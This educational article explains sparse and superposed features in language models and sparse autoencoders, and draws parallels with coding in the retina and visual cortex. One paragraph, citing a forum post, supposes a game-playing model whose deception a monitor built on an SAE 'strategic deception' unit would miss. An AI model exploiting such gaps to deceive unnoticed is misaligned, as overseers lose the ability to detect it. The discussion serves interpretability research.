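# What Sparse and Compressed Features in Neural Networks Encode, and How to Interpret Them

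## Features, sparse codes and three things a feature could report

A neural network turns an input, such as a text or an image, into an output by passing lists of numbers through processing steps called layers. Training sets the network's weights automatically, and nobody decides in advance what the numbers between layers will stand for. Interpretability researchers try to find out, often by splitting those numbers into features, which are properties of the input such as "this text is in German" or "this sentence mentions a dog". They have found many candidate features this way but have not settled what it means for a feature to be active. It could mean that some condition holds, that something has just changed, or that the input has crossed a sharp boundary.

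### Activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each layer, the network holds a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. We can picture an activation as a point, or as an arrow from the origin, in a space with one dimension per number.

Most language models are transformers, and in a transformer a token's activation builds up by addition. The token starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that the network looks up for it. Each layer then adds its own output to the running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the total after layer $\ell$ as

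$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, $\text{Attn}_k$ is what the attention module of layer $k$ adds (mostly information from earlier tokens), and $\text{MLP}_k$ is what its multi-layer perceptron adds (a calculation on this token alone). A layer can remove something from the stream only by adding its opposite. Each token starts from its own embedding, so anything token 60's stream contains about the previous 59 tokens came through attention.

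### Why single neurons mislead

A neuron, which is a single number in such a list, may represent one concept, such as "German", or respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in an image classifier that detect curves at a particular orientation, and another that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call neurons with several unrelated meanings polysemantic. These neurons make a network very hard to trace. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one connection between them stands for 25 connections between meanings.

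The usual alternative is to treat a feature as a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed mixture of neurons. To measure how strongly the feature is present, take the dot product of the activation with the direction. To add more of the feature, add a multiple of the direction. If every feature works like this, an activation is approximately a weighted sum,

$$h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i$$

with $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ its strength on this input. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong form of this linear representation hypothesis, on which all concepts work this way, from a weak form on which some do. The weak form has good support, since simple linear classifiers can read many properties off activations and adding a single direction can change what a model writes. Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong form.

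Superposition is the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons. A 1,000-dimensional space can hold only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are almost perpendicular. A network could therefore store more features than it has dimensions by using almost perpendicular directions. Reading one feature would then pick up a little of the others, and each neuron would take part in many features.

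Neurons can also become polysemantic in other ways. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two features stored in two neurons along perpendicular directions. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, although the directions are still perpendicular and there are no more features than dimensions. Training can also favour a polysemantic neuron directly because it lowers the loss. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires for feature A alone, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. For reasons like these, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage,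 Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that it does happen in small networks, which stored artificial features in superposition after training.

### Three features in two dimensions

The mechanism is easiest to see in a plane. Draw three arrows of length 1 from the origin, 120 degrees apart, and let each stand for one feature. The dot product of two such arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, so each arrow reads 1 against itself and −0.5 against either of the others. A cut-off then replaces negative readings with zero. (Many networks have this step built in, as a function named ReLU.)

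| True strengths of features 1, 2, 3 | Raw readings | After the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the cut-off removes all the interference and the reading is exact. With two active, each subtracts 0.5 from the other's reading, so both read at half their true strength. If one of the two is much weaker, it reads as zero. With all three active, the arrows cancel, and the activation is the same point as for an input with no features. Shi and colleagues, who work through this layout, note that no decoder could tell those two inputs apart.

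The layout therefore works well only if the features are rarely active together. Suppose each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Then among the inputs where any feature is active, about 1% have more than one active. If each feature is active on half of inputs, the figure is 57%. Researchers call this rarity sparsity, and a sparse code is a representation in which each input uses only a few of many features.

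Elhage and colleagues found the same dependence when they trained small networks to compress artificial features into a narrow layer and then recover them. When the features were active all the time, the networks gave each of the most important ones its own dimension and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, the networks also stored others at overlapping angles. Networks without a cut-off never did this. For three equally important and equally sparse features in a plane, the best arrangement is the triangle above. Shi and colleagues quantified the cut-off's contribution for two features at opposite ends of a single dimension. If each is active 1% of the time, a decoder with a cut-off recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder recovers 50%, however rare the features are.

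Storing a feature along a direction is therefore different from reading it back with a dot product. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) worked out how many dimensions each requires when at most $k$ out of $m$ features are active at once. If any decoding procedure is allowed, on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough. If a single dot product has to read each feature, the requirement rises to roughly $k^2 \log m$. In both cases $m$ can be enormous because it appears only inside a logarithm, whereas increasing $k$ raises the requirement much faster. A feature that stays on for forty tokens counts towards $k$ at all forty of them, while a feature that fires once counts at only one, so it matters which kind of feature a sparse code contains.

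### One text, three kinds of feature

Take a text that begins in English, turns to German at token 40 and goes back to English at token 80.

A state feature stays active for as long as some condition holds. A change feature is active when something begins, ends or is unexpected given the context, much as some cells in the eye respond more to an edge than to an evenly lit patch. A discontinuity is a place where a small move in activation space produces a large jump in a feature's strength or in the network's output. Idealised versions would behave as follows on this text.

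| Stage | State feature: "the text is German" | Change feature: "the language has switched" | German feature with a discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens 1–39, English | Off | Off | Off, even if a German surname moves the activation a little way towards "German" |
| Token 40, first German token | Turns on | Fires | Jumps to high strength once the activation crosses the boundary |
| Tokens 41–79, German | Stays on | Off | Stays high |
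| Token 80, first English token | Turns off | Fires again, or a separate "back to English" feature fires | Drops once the activation crosses back |
| After token 80, English | Off | Off | Off |

A change feature can track a change in the text or a departure from what was predicted. Suppose the English part ends with "the letter, in the original German, reads:", which makes the switch to German at token 40 predictable. A feature for the onset of German still fires there, but a feature for departures from prediction probably does not.

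The state and discontinuity columns give the same trace. A feature can hold steady for forty tokens and also have a sharp boundary, but there is no way to tell from the text alone whether it has one, because the text provides activations at tokens 39 and 40 and none in between.

Features of roughly this kind exist in real models. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) studied a single neuron that activates on German text in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They collected 10,000 activation values from English text and 10,000 from German, and could distinguish the two using the neuron's activation with an F1 score of 0.97. (F1 combines the share of German tokens detected with the share of detections that are correct; 1 is perfect.) A neuron that fired only at token 40 of the example text would detect one German token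 in forty and score below 0.05, so this neuron is much closer to the state column. But the test used text in one language at a time, so it doesn't show what the neuron does when the language switches.

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied mixed text by replacing the final noun of a sentence with its equivalent in another language. After a Spanish beginning, a French noun activated the Spanish feature more than the same noun did alone, though less than a Spanish noun did in that position. The French feature weakened. These features therefore respond to the surrounding text as well as to the word. By analogy, a German feature at token 40, after 39 English tokens, might well start at partial strength and then increase, which is a less clean pattern than any column of the table shows.

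### Three axes of change

"Change" can mean at least three different comparisons here, and arguments about features tend to slide from one to another.

The table above compares neighbouring tokens at a fixed layer. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) measures how long features persist across tokens. When a feature fires, the activation's alignment with that feature's direction rises above its average, and the paper measures what fraction of this extra alignment remains a given number of tokens later. A value of 1 means all of it remains, and 0 means the alignment has returned to its average. The fraction decayed at very different rates for different features. When each feature could learn its own timescale, most became fast, closely tied to the current token, and a small minority became slow. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) also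 looks across tokens, but splits each activation into a part that earlier context predicts and a part that is new at the current token.

A different comparison fixes the token and looks at what one layer adds to the residual stream. Every output of an attention module or an MLP is a change in this sense, whatever is happening in the text. For example, at token 60, twenty tokens into the German passage, nothing about the language is new. But each token's stream starts from its own embedding, so the layer containing Pythia-70M's German neuron still writes "German" into the stream of token 60. The neuron looks like a state feature when followed across the text, even though its output is an update to the stream. Finding that dictionary features trained on MLP outputs describe updates therefore doesn't show whether they describe changes in the text.

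The remaining comparison needs no sequence at all. Take two activations, say those of tokens 39 and 40, and blend them:

$$h(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,h_{39} + \alpha\,h_{40}$$

We can vary $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, feed each blend to the rest of the network, and plot the feature's strength or the output. A jump in the plot is a discontinuity, and a steady slope means there is none on that path. The three arrows in the plane give an example of the second case. As the blend moves from arrow 1 to arrow 2, the reading for feature 1 falls in a straight line to zero at $\alpha = 2/3$ and stays there, while the reading for feature 2 stays at zero until $\alpha = 1/3$ and then rises. Between those points, both features read as partly active. The cut-off produces corners in the graph but no jumps, so a feature that is often exactly zero need not have a sharp boundary.

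### What goes wrong with the wrong reading

Suppose someone labels a feature "German text" because the inputs that activate it most strongly each contain a German word. If it is really a change feature, it is inactive from token 41 to token 79, and a monitor that samples token 60 will classify the text as not German. Conversely, someone who mistakes a state feature for a switch detector would count forty switches where there was one. Removing a change feature at token 60 has no effect, so an experimenter could also wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use it.

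Common ways of scoring features hide the problem. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of interpretability tools for the Qwen language models, includes a toxicity detector that counts a feature as firing on a text if it is active at any token. A handful of features chosen this way reach F1 scores above 0.90 on English. The detector is useful, but it gives the same score to a feature that fires once at the first insult and one that stays active throughout a tirade. Real traces are also often irregular. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes features for concepts that commonly fire at scattered positions across a passage, which fits neither the state column nor the change column.

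### Network features and SAE features

Some of that irregularity may come from the tool used to estimate features. A network feature is a property of the input that the network itself represents and uses. Researchers cannot observe network features directly, so they estimate them, most often with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to reconstruct activations using a large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Each unit is an SAE feature, which has a direction in activation space and a strength on each input, and may or may not match a network feature.

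The forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same* describes a hypothetical mismatch between an SAE's features and the model's. A language model is trained on data without Wikipedia, and an SAE is then trained on the model's activations for text that includes Wikipedia. The SAE will probably devote a unit to Wikipedia's citation syntax because that helps it compress those activations, although the model's training provided no incentive to dedicate a direction to that syntax. In the post's second example, an SAE trained on a model that plays strategy games might find a "strategic deception" unit when the model actually uses a broader "power dynamics" feature. A monitor built on that unit would miss deception that arises from the broader feature in other settings.

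Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether networks consist of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. Either way, the evidence for a feature can be graded. Shi and colleagues use six levels, from showing that some decoder can read a property better than chance to giving an account that correctly predicts what the network will do under new interventions. The evidence for the German neuron is well above the lowest level. When Quirke and colleagues held the neuron at its average value for English, the model's loss on German text rose by over 10%. They also found later neurons that complete common German word sequences only if this one is active.

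An SAE feature's trace is weaker evidence than that, even about timing. Luo and colleagues found that after an SAE feature fires, the activation on average stays tilted towards its direction for a while, and that feeding the feature's past strength back in reduces the SAE's error on later tokens. The SAE was leaving out part of a signal that the network still carried. In the example text, an SAE feature for German could fire at token 40 and stop firing by token 45, while the residual stream stayed tilted towards the German direction until token 80.

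## What the eye and the visual cortex encode

Neuroscientists were asking what a neuron's activity stands for long before language models existed, and they have the most evidence about vision. Light falls on receptors in the retina, at the back of the eye. After some processing there, the retina's output neurons, called ganglion cells, send electrical impulses down the optic nerve. In mammals, the main route then leads through a relay to the primary visual cortex, or V1. By the rough figures in *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* (Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues, 2019), signals from 100 million receptors pass through a bottleneck of 1 million optic nerve fibres, then spread out across more than 100 million neurons in V1.

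### Efficient coding

Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, proposed three things that relays in a sensory pathway might do. They might detect "passwords", stimuli that call for a particular response, such as a small moving object for a hungry frog. They might act as filters that other parts of the nervous system adjust. Or they might recode messages to remove redundancy while losing little information. Most of the chapter is about this last idea, now called the efficient coding hypothesis. Similarly, newspapers don't report that the sun set last night, because readers expect it and will assume it happened unless told otherwise.

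Barlow defined redundancy as the fraction of a channel's capacity that its messages leave unused,

$$\text{redundancy} = 1 - \frac{H}{CT}$$

where $H$ is the average information in a message, $T$ is the message's average duration and $C$ is the most information the channel can carry per unit of time. In Barlow's simplified model, a nerve fibre either fires or stays silent in each short interval, and a relay can change only the average rate of firing. Reducing redundancy then means using fewer impulses for the same information. The relay should give the commonest input the output with no impulses and the rarest input the output with the most.

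In Barlow's example, two input fibres, A and B, both fire rarely, and B almost never fires without A. The frequencies below are invented for illustration.

| Input | Times per 100 intervals | Impulses in | Output | Impulses out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80 | 0 | Neither | 0 |
| A and B | 12 | 2 | X alone | 1 |
| A alone | 7 | 1 | Y alone | 1 |
| B alone | 1 | 1 | X and Y | 2 |

Over 100 intervals, the inputs use 32 impulses and the outputs use 21. Redundancy falls from about 24% to 1%, and anyone who knows the code can still work out every input from X and Y. Y now fires exactly when A and B differ. If A and B were the same fibre at two successive moments, Y would be a change detector, and it would have become one only because the fibre's activity is usually the same at both moments.

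Under this hypothesis, a single neuron might respond only to changes while the whole code still carries the steady state. Barlow also pointed out that an efficient code tends to subtract averages such as the mean light level, even though the pupil has to adjust to it.

### Centre and surround

Many ganglion cells compare a small patch of the image with the area around it. Sachdev, Krause and Mazer (2012), in *Surround suppression and sparse coding in visual and barrel cortices*, describe the two main types. An ON-centre cell fires more when light falls on the centre of its receptive field (the region it responds to) and less when light falls on the surround. An OFF-centre cell does the opposite. When light covers the whole field evenly, the two effects cancel.

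For example, in a row of brightness values, we can subtract half of each adjacent value from the value at each position. This is the same as sliding the weights (−0.5, 1, −0.5) along the row.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Filter output | – | 0 | −5 | +5 | 0 | – |

At position 3 the sum is −5 + 10 − 10 = −5, and at position 4 it is −5 + 20 − 10 = +5. At positions 2 and 5 the neighbours cancel the centre, so the sum is 0. Positions 1 and 6 are left out because each lacks a neighbour. A neuron can't fire at a negative rate, so ON-centre cells would carry the +5 and OFF-centre cells the −5.

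Adding 100 to every brightness leaves the output unchanged, so this filter discards the overall level of light. It also gives zero on an even slope such as 10, 12, 14. With a weaker surround of −0.4 on each side, the cancellation is only partial, and the outputs at positions 2 to 5 are 2, −2, 8 and 4. The edge still stands out, but the outputs on the flat parts now weakly reflect their brightness.

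When brightness steps up by $s$ at an edge in the image, the filter gives $-s/2$ and $+s/2$, which grow smoothly in magnitude as $s$ grows. So although the edge is sharp, the cell's response to it has no discontinuity in the sense used for features.

Srinivasan, Laughlin and Dubs (1982), in *Predictive coding*, interpreted the surround as a prediction. Neighbouring points in natural images usually have similar brightness, so their average is a good guess at the brightness of the centre. Meister (2004) writes the calculation for a row of points as

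$$\text{response} \approx I_0 - \tfrac{1}{2}(I_{-1} + I_1)$$

where $I_0$ is the brightness at the centre and the bracket contains its two neighbours. The cell passes on only the error in the guess.

This helps because neurons are noisy and can signal only a limited number of distinguishable levels. Suppose a cell has 100 levels and brightness ranges from 0 to 1,000. Signalling brightness directly allows steps of 10 units. If the guess is usually within 50 units of the truth, the same 100 levels can cover the error in steps of 1 unit. In dim light the receptor signals are unreliable, so a good prediction has to average over a wider area. Srinivasan and colleagues predicted that the surround should become weaker and more diffuse as the light dims, and they found this in neurons of the fly's eye. They also noted that their scheme satisfies Barlow's redundancy reduction hypothesis.

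Hosoya and colleagues (2005) found that when the visual environment changes, the receptive fields of ganglion cells adjust within a few seconds in a way that improves prediction of the new environment. Johnston, Seibel and colleagues (2019) traced a retinal circuit that adapts in this way to the orientation of visual features. The same ganglion cell can therefore respond differently to the same pattern, depending on what the eye has recently seen.

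### Steady light and changing light

The brightness of a point also usually changes little from one moment to the next, so a cell can subtract the point's recent brightness just as it subtracts the brightness of neighbouring points. The more it subtracts, the more it responds to changes in brightness rather than to the brightness level.

Suppose a light's brightness jumps from 10 to 20 and stays there. A running average of past brightness starts at 10 and moves halfway towards the current brightness at each step. One cell subtracts the whole average from the current brightness, and another subtracts half the average.

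| | Before | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Much later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Running average | 10 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 20 |
| Subtract all of it | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Subtract half of it | 5 | 15 | 12.5 | 11.25 | 10.6 | 10 |

Physiologists would call the first cell transient because its response dies away. They would call the second sustained because its response jumps at the change and then settles at a level that depends on the light. Someone who recorded only the first two steps might think both cells were change detectors.

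*What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) summarises what Haldan Keffer Hartline found when he shone a small spot of light into a frog's eye. ON cells began firing soon after the spot appeared, reached a rate that depended on its intensity and size, and then fired slowly less and less while it stayed. OFF cells began firing when the spot disappeared and continued for a long time unless the light returned. ON-OFF cells fired a short burst when the spot appeared and another when it disappeared, and were silent in between.

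### The frog's detectors

Lettvin and colleagues suspected that spots of light would reveal little about a frog's retina if it picks out patterns that matter to the frog, so they showed the frog things it might eat or flee from. They recorded from single optic nerve fibres while using magnets to move objects around the inside of a metal hemisphere in front of the eye. Almost all the fibres belonged to one of four types, and a small group of others tracked darkness.

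| Fibre | What starts it firing | What happens if the scene then stays still |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | A sharp edge enters its field, lighter or darker than the background | Keeps firing |
| Convexity | A small dark object, or a dark corner, enters its field | Keeps firing if the object lies inside the field |
| Moving edge | Any visible edge moves through its field | Stops |
| Dimming | The light falls, or a dark object enters | Fires for a long time, then fades |
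| Darkness (rare) | Its rate rises as the surroundings get darker | Keeps signalling the level |

In the frog's optic nerve, contrast and convexity fibres outnumber moving-edge and dimming fibres by about 30 to 1. Most of the nerve's fibres can therefore keep firing at a motionless object, although Lettvin and colleagues report that a frog will starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move.

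The convexity fibres suggest part of the explanation, because their response depends on what happened earlier as well as what is currently in view. A small dark object has to move into the field before they fire. If the experimenters then darkened the room for a tenth of a second, the firing stopped for good, even though the object was still there when the light came back. "A small dark object has moved in, and the view has not gone dark since" is therefore a more accurate label than "a small dark object is present".

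For the convexity fibres to respond, an object also had to move relative to its background. Lettvin and colleagues waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye, and the fibres did not respond. The fibres responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

These fibres also come closest to the third kind of feature, the one with a sharp boundary. Their response hardly depended on how much darker the object was than its background, as long as it was visibly darker and had a clear edge. The response therefore looks more yes-or-no than graded. To show a true discontinuity, an experimenter would have to raise the contrast in tiny steps and look for a jump in the response.

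The frog's visual system fits Barlow's password idea better than the efficient coding hypothesis. A code that only removed redundancy would let the brain recover the whole image, but much of the detail in a still scene seems never to reach the frog's brain. Barlow thought the two ideas were compatible and that relays could both detect passwords and remove redundancy.

### Image differences in cat cortex

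*Primary visual cortex represents the difference between past and present*, a *Cerebral Cortex* paper from Dirk Jancke's group, found that V1 in cats often doesn't put the complete image back together, even though it has many more neurons than the optic nerve has fibres. The researchers filtered natural images to keep only vertical or only horizontal contours, or overlaid the two, and showed them in sequence. They measured the response with a dye whose light signal changes with the voltage across neurons' membranes.

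At 10 images per second, the activity matched the difference in orientation between the current image and the one before, not the current image itself. For example, when horizontal contours were added to vertical ones already there, the activity matched the horizontal ones. At 33 images per second, the activity matched the current image.

Two properties of neurons could together explain the result at the slower rate. Neurons adapt, so those that prefer vertical contours respond less to a vertical pattern that persists. Many neurons also fire when their preferred pattern disappears. Their combined responses therefore indicate which patterns have appeared or disappeared since the previous image. At 33 images per second, each image lasts only 30 milliseconds, which may be too short for this comparison between images to develop.

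The dye records many neurons at once, so the experiment doesn't show that individual cells were pure change detectors. *Relating Information, Encoding and Adaptation* (Eriksson, Valentiniene and Papaioannou, 2010) proposes that neurons in visual cortex encode a combination of the current image and the previous one, in proportions that shift over time. *Visual cortex combines a stimulus and an error-like signal* (Eriksson and colleagues, 2012) reports both signals within V1, in a balance that depended on time, position and contrast. *Perception of the difference between past and present stimulus* (Staadt, Philipp and colleagues, 2020), from Jancke's group, describes a rare illusion in which people see the difference between two orientations rather than either of them. Since the illusion is rare, the brain seems usually able to restore the picture from signals that partly encode change.

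Some V1 neurons track the animal's situation, even without input from the eyes. Lee, Adenekan and colleagues (2026), in *A cognitive representation in primary visual cortex modulated by vision*, recorded from rats running a navigation task in the dark. Many V1 neurons tracked the rat's progress along its path, and did so across different paths with the same pattern of turns. When the lights came on, what the rat saw changed the strength of this signal but did not replace it.

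### Sparse coding of natural images

Some neurons in V1, called simple cells, respond to an edge or bar at a particular place and angle. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked whether one general principle could account for them. They treated a small patch of a natural image as a weighted sum of patterns,

$$x \approx \sum_i a_i \phi_i$$

where $x$ is the list of pixel values, $\phi_i$ is pattern $i$ and $a_i$ is how strongly the model uses that pattern. This is the same form as a sum of feature directions in a neural network, and sparse autoencoders descend from this work. The model looks for patterns and strengths that minimise

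$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big\lVert x - \sum_i a_i \phi_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, measured here by the sum of the absolute strengths, one common choice. The number $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two, with a larger $\lambda$ allowing more error in exchange for less activity.

Consider a patch with just two pixels, both of brightness 1, and $\lambda$ set to 0.1. If the model has one pattern for each pixel, it minimizes the sum of the error and activity terms by using both patterns at strength 0.9. The error term is then 0.01 and the activity term is 0.18, for a total of 0.19. If the model also has a third pattern, of length 1, in which both pixels are equally bright, it can use that pattern alone at strength 1.31 and reduce the total to about 0.14. So if natural images often contain pairs of equally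 bright pixels, having a pattern for the pair lowers the model's total.

Training finds such patterns by alternating between two steps. The patterns start as random noise. For each image patch, the model first keeps the patterns fixed and searches for the strengths that minimise the cost. It then keeps the strengths fixed and nudges each pattern to reduce the remaining error,

$$\Delta\phi_i = \eta\, a_i \Big(x - \sum_j a_j \phi_j\Big)$$

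with $\eta$ a small step size. Only patterns that took part in the reconstruction change. A further rule controls the size of the patterns. Without it, the model could double every pattern, halve every strength and so halve the penalty without encoding anything better.

After training on many patches, most of the patterns had become small oriented edges, much like the receptive fields of simple cells. Edges appear because natural images contain many of them and one edge pattern can replace many single-pixel patterns, even though the objective does not specify edges.

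The result is good evidence that simple cells suit the statistics of natural images, but it doesn't prove that V1 minimises this particular objective function. Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, note that the match to real receptive fields was imperfect. The learning rule is also biologically implausible, because adjusting one connection requires the activities and patterns of all the other units, and a real synapse is unlikely to have that information. Zylberberg and colleagues built SAILnet, a model that adjusts each connection using only the activity of the two neurons it joins. Trained on patches of 256 pixels, its 1,536 units learned the main varieties of receptive field in macaque V1, including small unoriented ones, and used an average of 75 impulses per patch. Different learning rules can therefore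 lead to similar edge detectors.

Sparse coding also differs from coding change over time. These models learned from still patches, so an active unit means that its edge is present. Olshausen and Field first removed some redundancy by "whitening" the images with a filter that reduces the correlations between pixels. Centre-surround cells in the retina do roughly the same thing. In this account, the eye passes on differences across space, and the cortex then uses a few units to describe the structure that remains.

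A sparse code also combines some advantages of two extremes that Beyeler and colleagues describe. If each of 100 neurons stands for one thing, the population can represent only 100 things. If any combination of neurons can be active, there are about $10^{30}$ combinations, but each neuron takes part in many of them, and the combinations' meanings interfere. With exactly five neurons active at a time, there are about 75 million combinations, and any two usually share few neurons.

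### How sparse is visual cortex?

Testing the theory against recordings is harder than it sounds, partly because "sparse" has several meanings. Population sparseness measures how far the response to one image is concentrated in a few neurons. Lifetime sparseness measures how far one neuron's responses are concentrated on a few images. Activity sparseness is simply the fraction of neurons that are silent. A standard formula for the first two is

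$$S = \frac{1 - \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum r_i\right)^2 \Big/ \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum r_i^2\right)}{1 - 1/n}$$

where the $r_i$ are $n$ responses, either of different neurons to one image or of one neuron to different images. It runs from 0, when all the responses are equal, to 1, when only one is above zero. Suppose four neurons respond to an image at 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Their population sparseness is about 0.94, but their activity sparseness is 0, because none of them is silent. Two researchers could look at this response and disagree about whether it is sparse.

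Pietro Berkes and colleagues recorded from V1 while awake ferrets watched natural movies, and found that the activity became less sparse as the animals grew up. This is a challenge to sparse coding, because if the cortex learns a sparse code from experience, it seems that activity should become sparser with age.

In *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) answered that whether a network becomes more or less sparse as it learns depends on its starting point. They trained SAILnet twice on natural images, changing only its initial state. With high firing thresholds and strong inhibition between neurons, the network began almost silent and became less sparse as it learned. With low thresholds and weaker inhibition, it became more sparse. Both versions ended with similar sparseness and similar receptive fields.

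Olshausen and Field's model behaved the same way when Zylberberg and DeWeese changed only the size of its initial patterns. Small patterns need large strengths to reconstruct an image, and the model penalizes large strengths. It therefore switches off many units at first and switches them back on as the patterns grow.

The reply removes the contradiction, but it doesn't show that young ferrets start out in the extra-sparse state the model requires. It also weakens the test, because if a sparse coding network can become either more or less sparse as it learns, the trend in the ferrets is weak evidence about whether the cortex uses a sparse code.

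Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, recorded about 10,000 V1 neurons at once while mice saw 2,800 natural images. They ranked the independent patterns of shared activity by variance and found that the variance of the $n$th pattern was roughly proportional to $1/n$. This decline is slow enough that a short list of patterns cannot summarise the response. The researchers also proved that if the variance fell off any more slowly, the response could not be a smooth function of the image, and tiny changes in the image could dominate the activity.

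This counts against the idea that V1 reduces images to a few dimensions, but not directly against sparse coding. If a thousand neurons each responded to a different image, their activity would be extremely sparse, yet describing it would take about a thousand dimensions. Evidence that many neurons are active at once is a stronger objection. Beyeler and colleagues acknowledge recent findings that V1 activity may be less sparse than researchers had thought, but reply that a sparse coding scheme differs from sparse activity and that V1 still encodes images efficiently. The distinction is fair, but it leaves the theory with fewer predictions that a recording could contradict, and no one has set a level of activity above which a code stops being sparse.

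Sachdev and colleagues review evidence that V1 neurons respond more selectively when a natural stimulus covers the area around their receptive field as well as the field itself. Stimulating the surround suppresses responses that the wider image makes redundant. Small stimuli on a blank screen evoke much less of this suppression, so they can make the cortex look less sparse than it is in ordinary vision.

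Ordinary vision also involves moving the eyes. Ito, Joana and colleagues (2022), in *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1*, let two macaques look freely around natural scenes. They compared V1 neurons' responses when a scene first appeared with their responses each time the eyes landed on a new spot. The pauses between eye movements most often lasted around 130 milliseconds in one monkey and 190 in the other. Even a motionless scene therefore reaches the cortex as several new images a second, a rate closer to that of the slow sequence in the cat experiment than the fast one.

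Ito and colleagues found that neurons in the upper layers of V1 had higher lifetime sparseness during free viewing than when scenes were flashed, meaning that they responded to a smaller share of the image patches. There was no significant increase in the middle or lower layers. Of the 217 neurons, 187 responded to new fixations and only 116 to the flashed scenes. Part of that gap may come from the design, since each trial had one flash but an average of 14 to 18 fixations, which makes weak responses to fixations easier to detect. Still, individual neurons can become more selective while more of the population responds over the course of viewing a scene.

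## How a sparse autoencoder extracts features

Olshausen and Field's model searches for the best feature strengths for each image patch. An SAE learns to compute them with one matrix multiplication and a cut-off. Bricken and colleagues preferred the SAE's method for language models because it scales to billions of activations, and because a more powerful search might recover features that the language model can't access, since it can't run such a search itself.

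### One pass through an SAE

To train an SAE, researchers first run a language model over a large body of text and store each token's activation at a chosen layer. They normally train a separate SAE for each layer. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a set of SAEs and related tools for the Gemma 3 language models.

The SAE encodes an activation $h$ as a much longer list of strengths $a$, then decodes that list into a reconstruction $\hat h$:

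$$a = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} a_i d_i$$

Here $M$ is the number of units, which in *Qwen-Scope* is 16 or 64 times the number of entries in $h$. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per unit. Unit $i$ takes the dot product of its row with $h$ and adds its offset from $b_{\text{enc}}$. The function $\sigma$ sets negative results to zero, and in some designs small positive ones too. The result is $a_i$, the strength of SAE feature $i$. To decode, the SAE multiplies each unit's direction $d_i$ by its strength and adds the products to a fixed vector, $b_{\text{dec}}$. The $M$ directions together are the dictionary.

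Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, averaged over many activations. In the design that Bricken and colleagues used, the loss for one activation is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

Apart from a factor of ½, this is Olshausen and Field's objective. The second term, called an L1 penalty, is $\lambda$ times the total strength of the active units. Fixing the length of each direction at 1 serves the same purpose as their rule on pattern size.

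A small example uses an activation with two entries, $h = (2, 0.3)$, and an SAE with four units. Each unit's encoder row equals its direction, every encoder offset is −0.5, $b_{\text{dec}}$ is zero and $\lambda$ is 1.

| Unit | Direction | Dot product with $h$ | After the offset | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | −2.0 | −2.5 | 0 |
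| 4 | (0, −1) | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0 |

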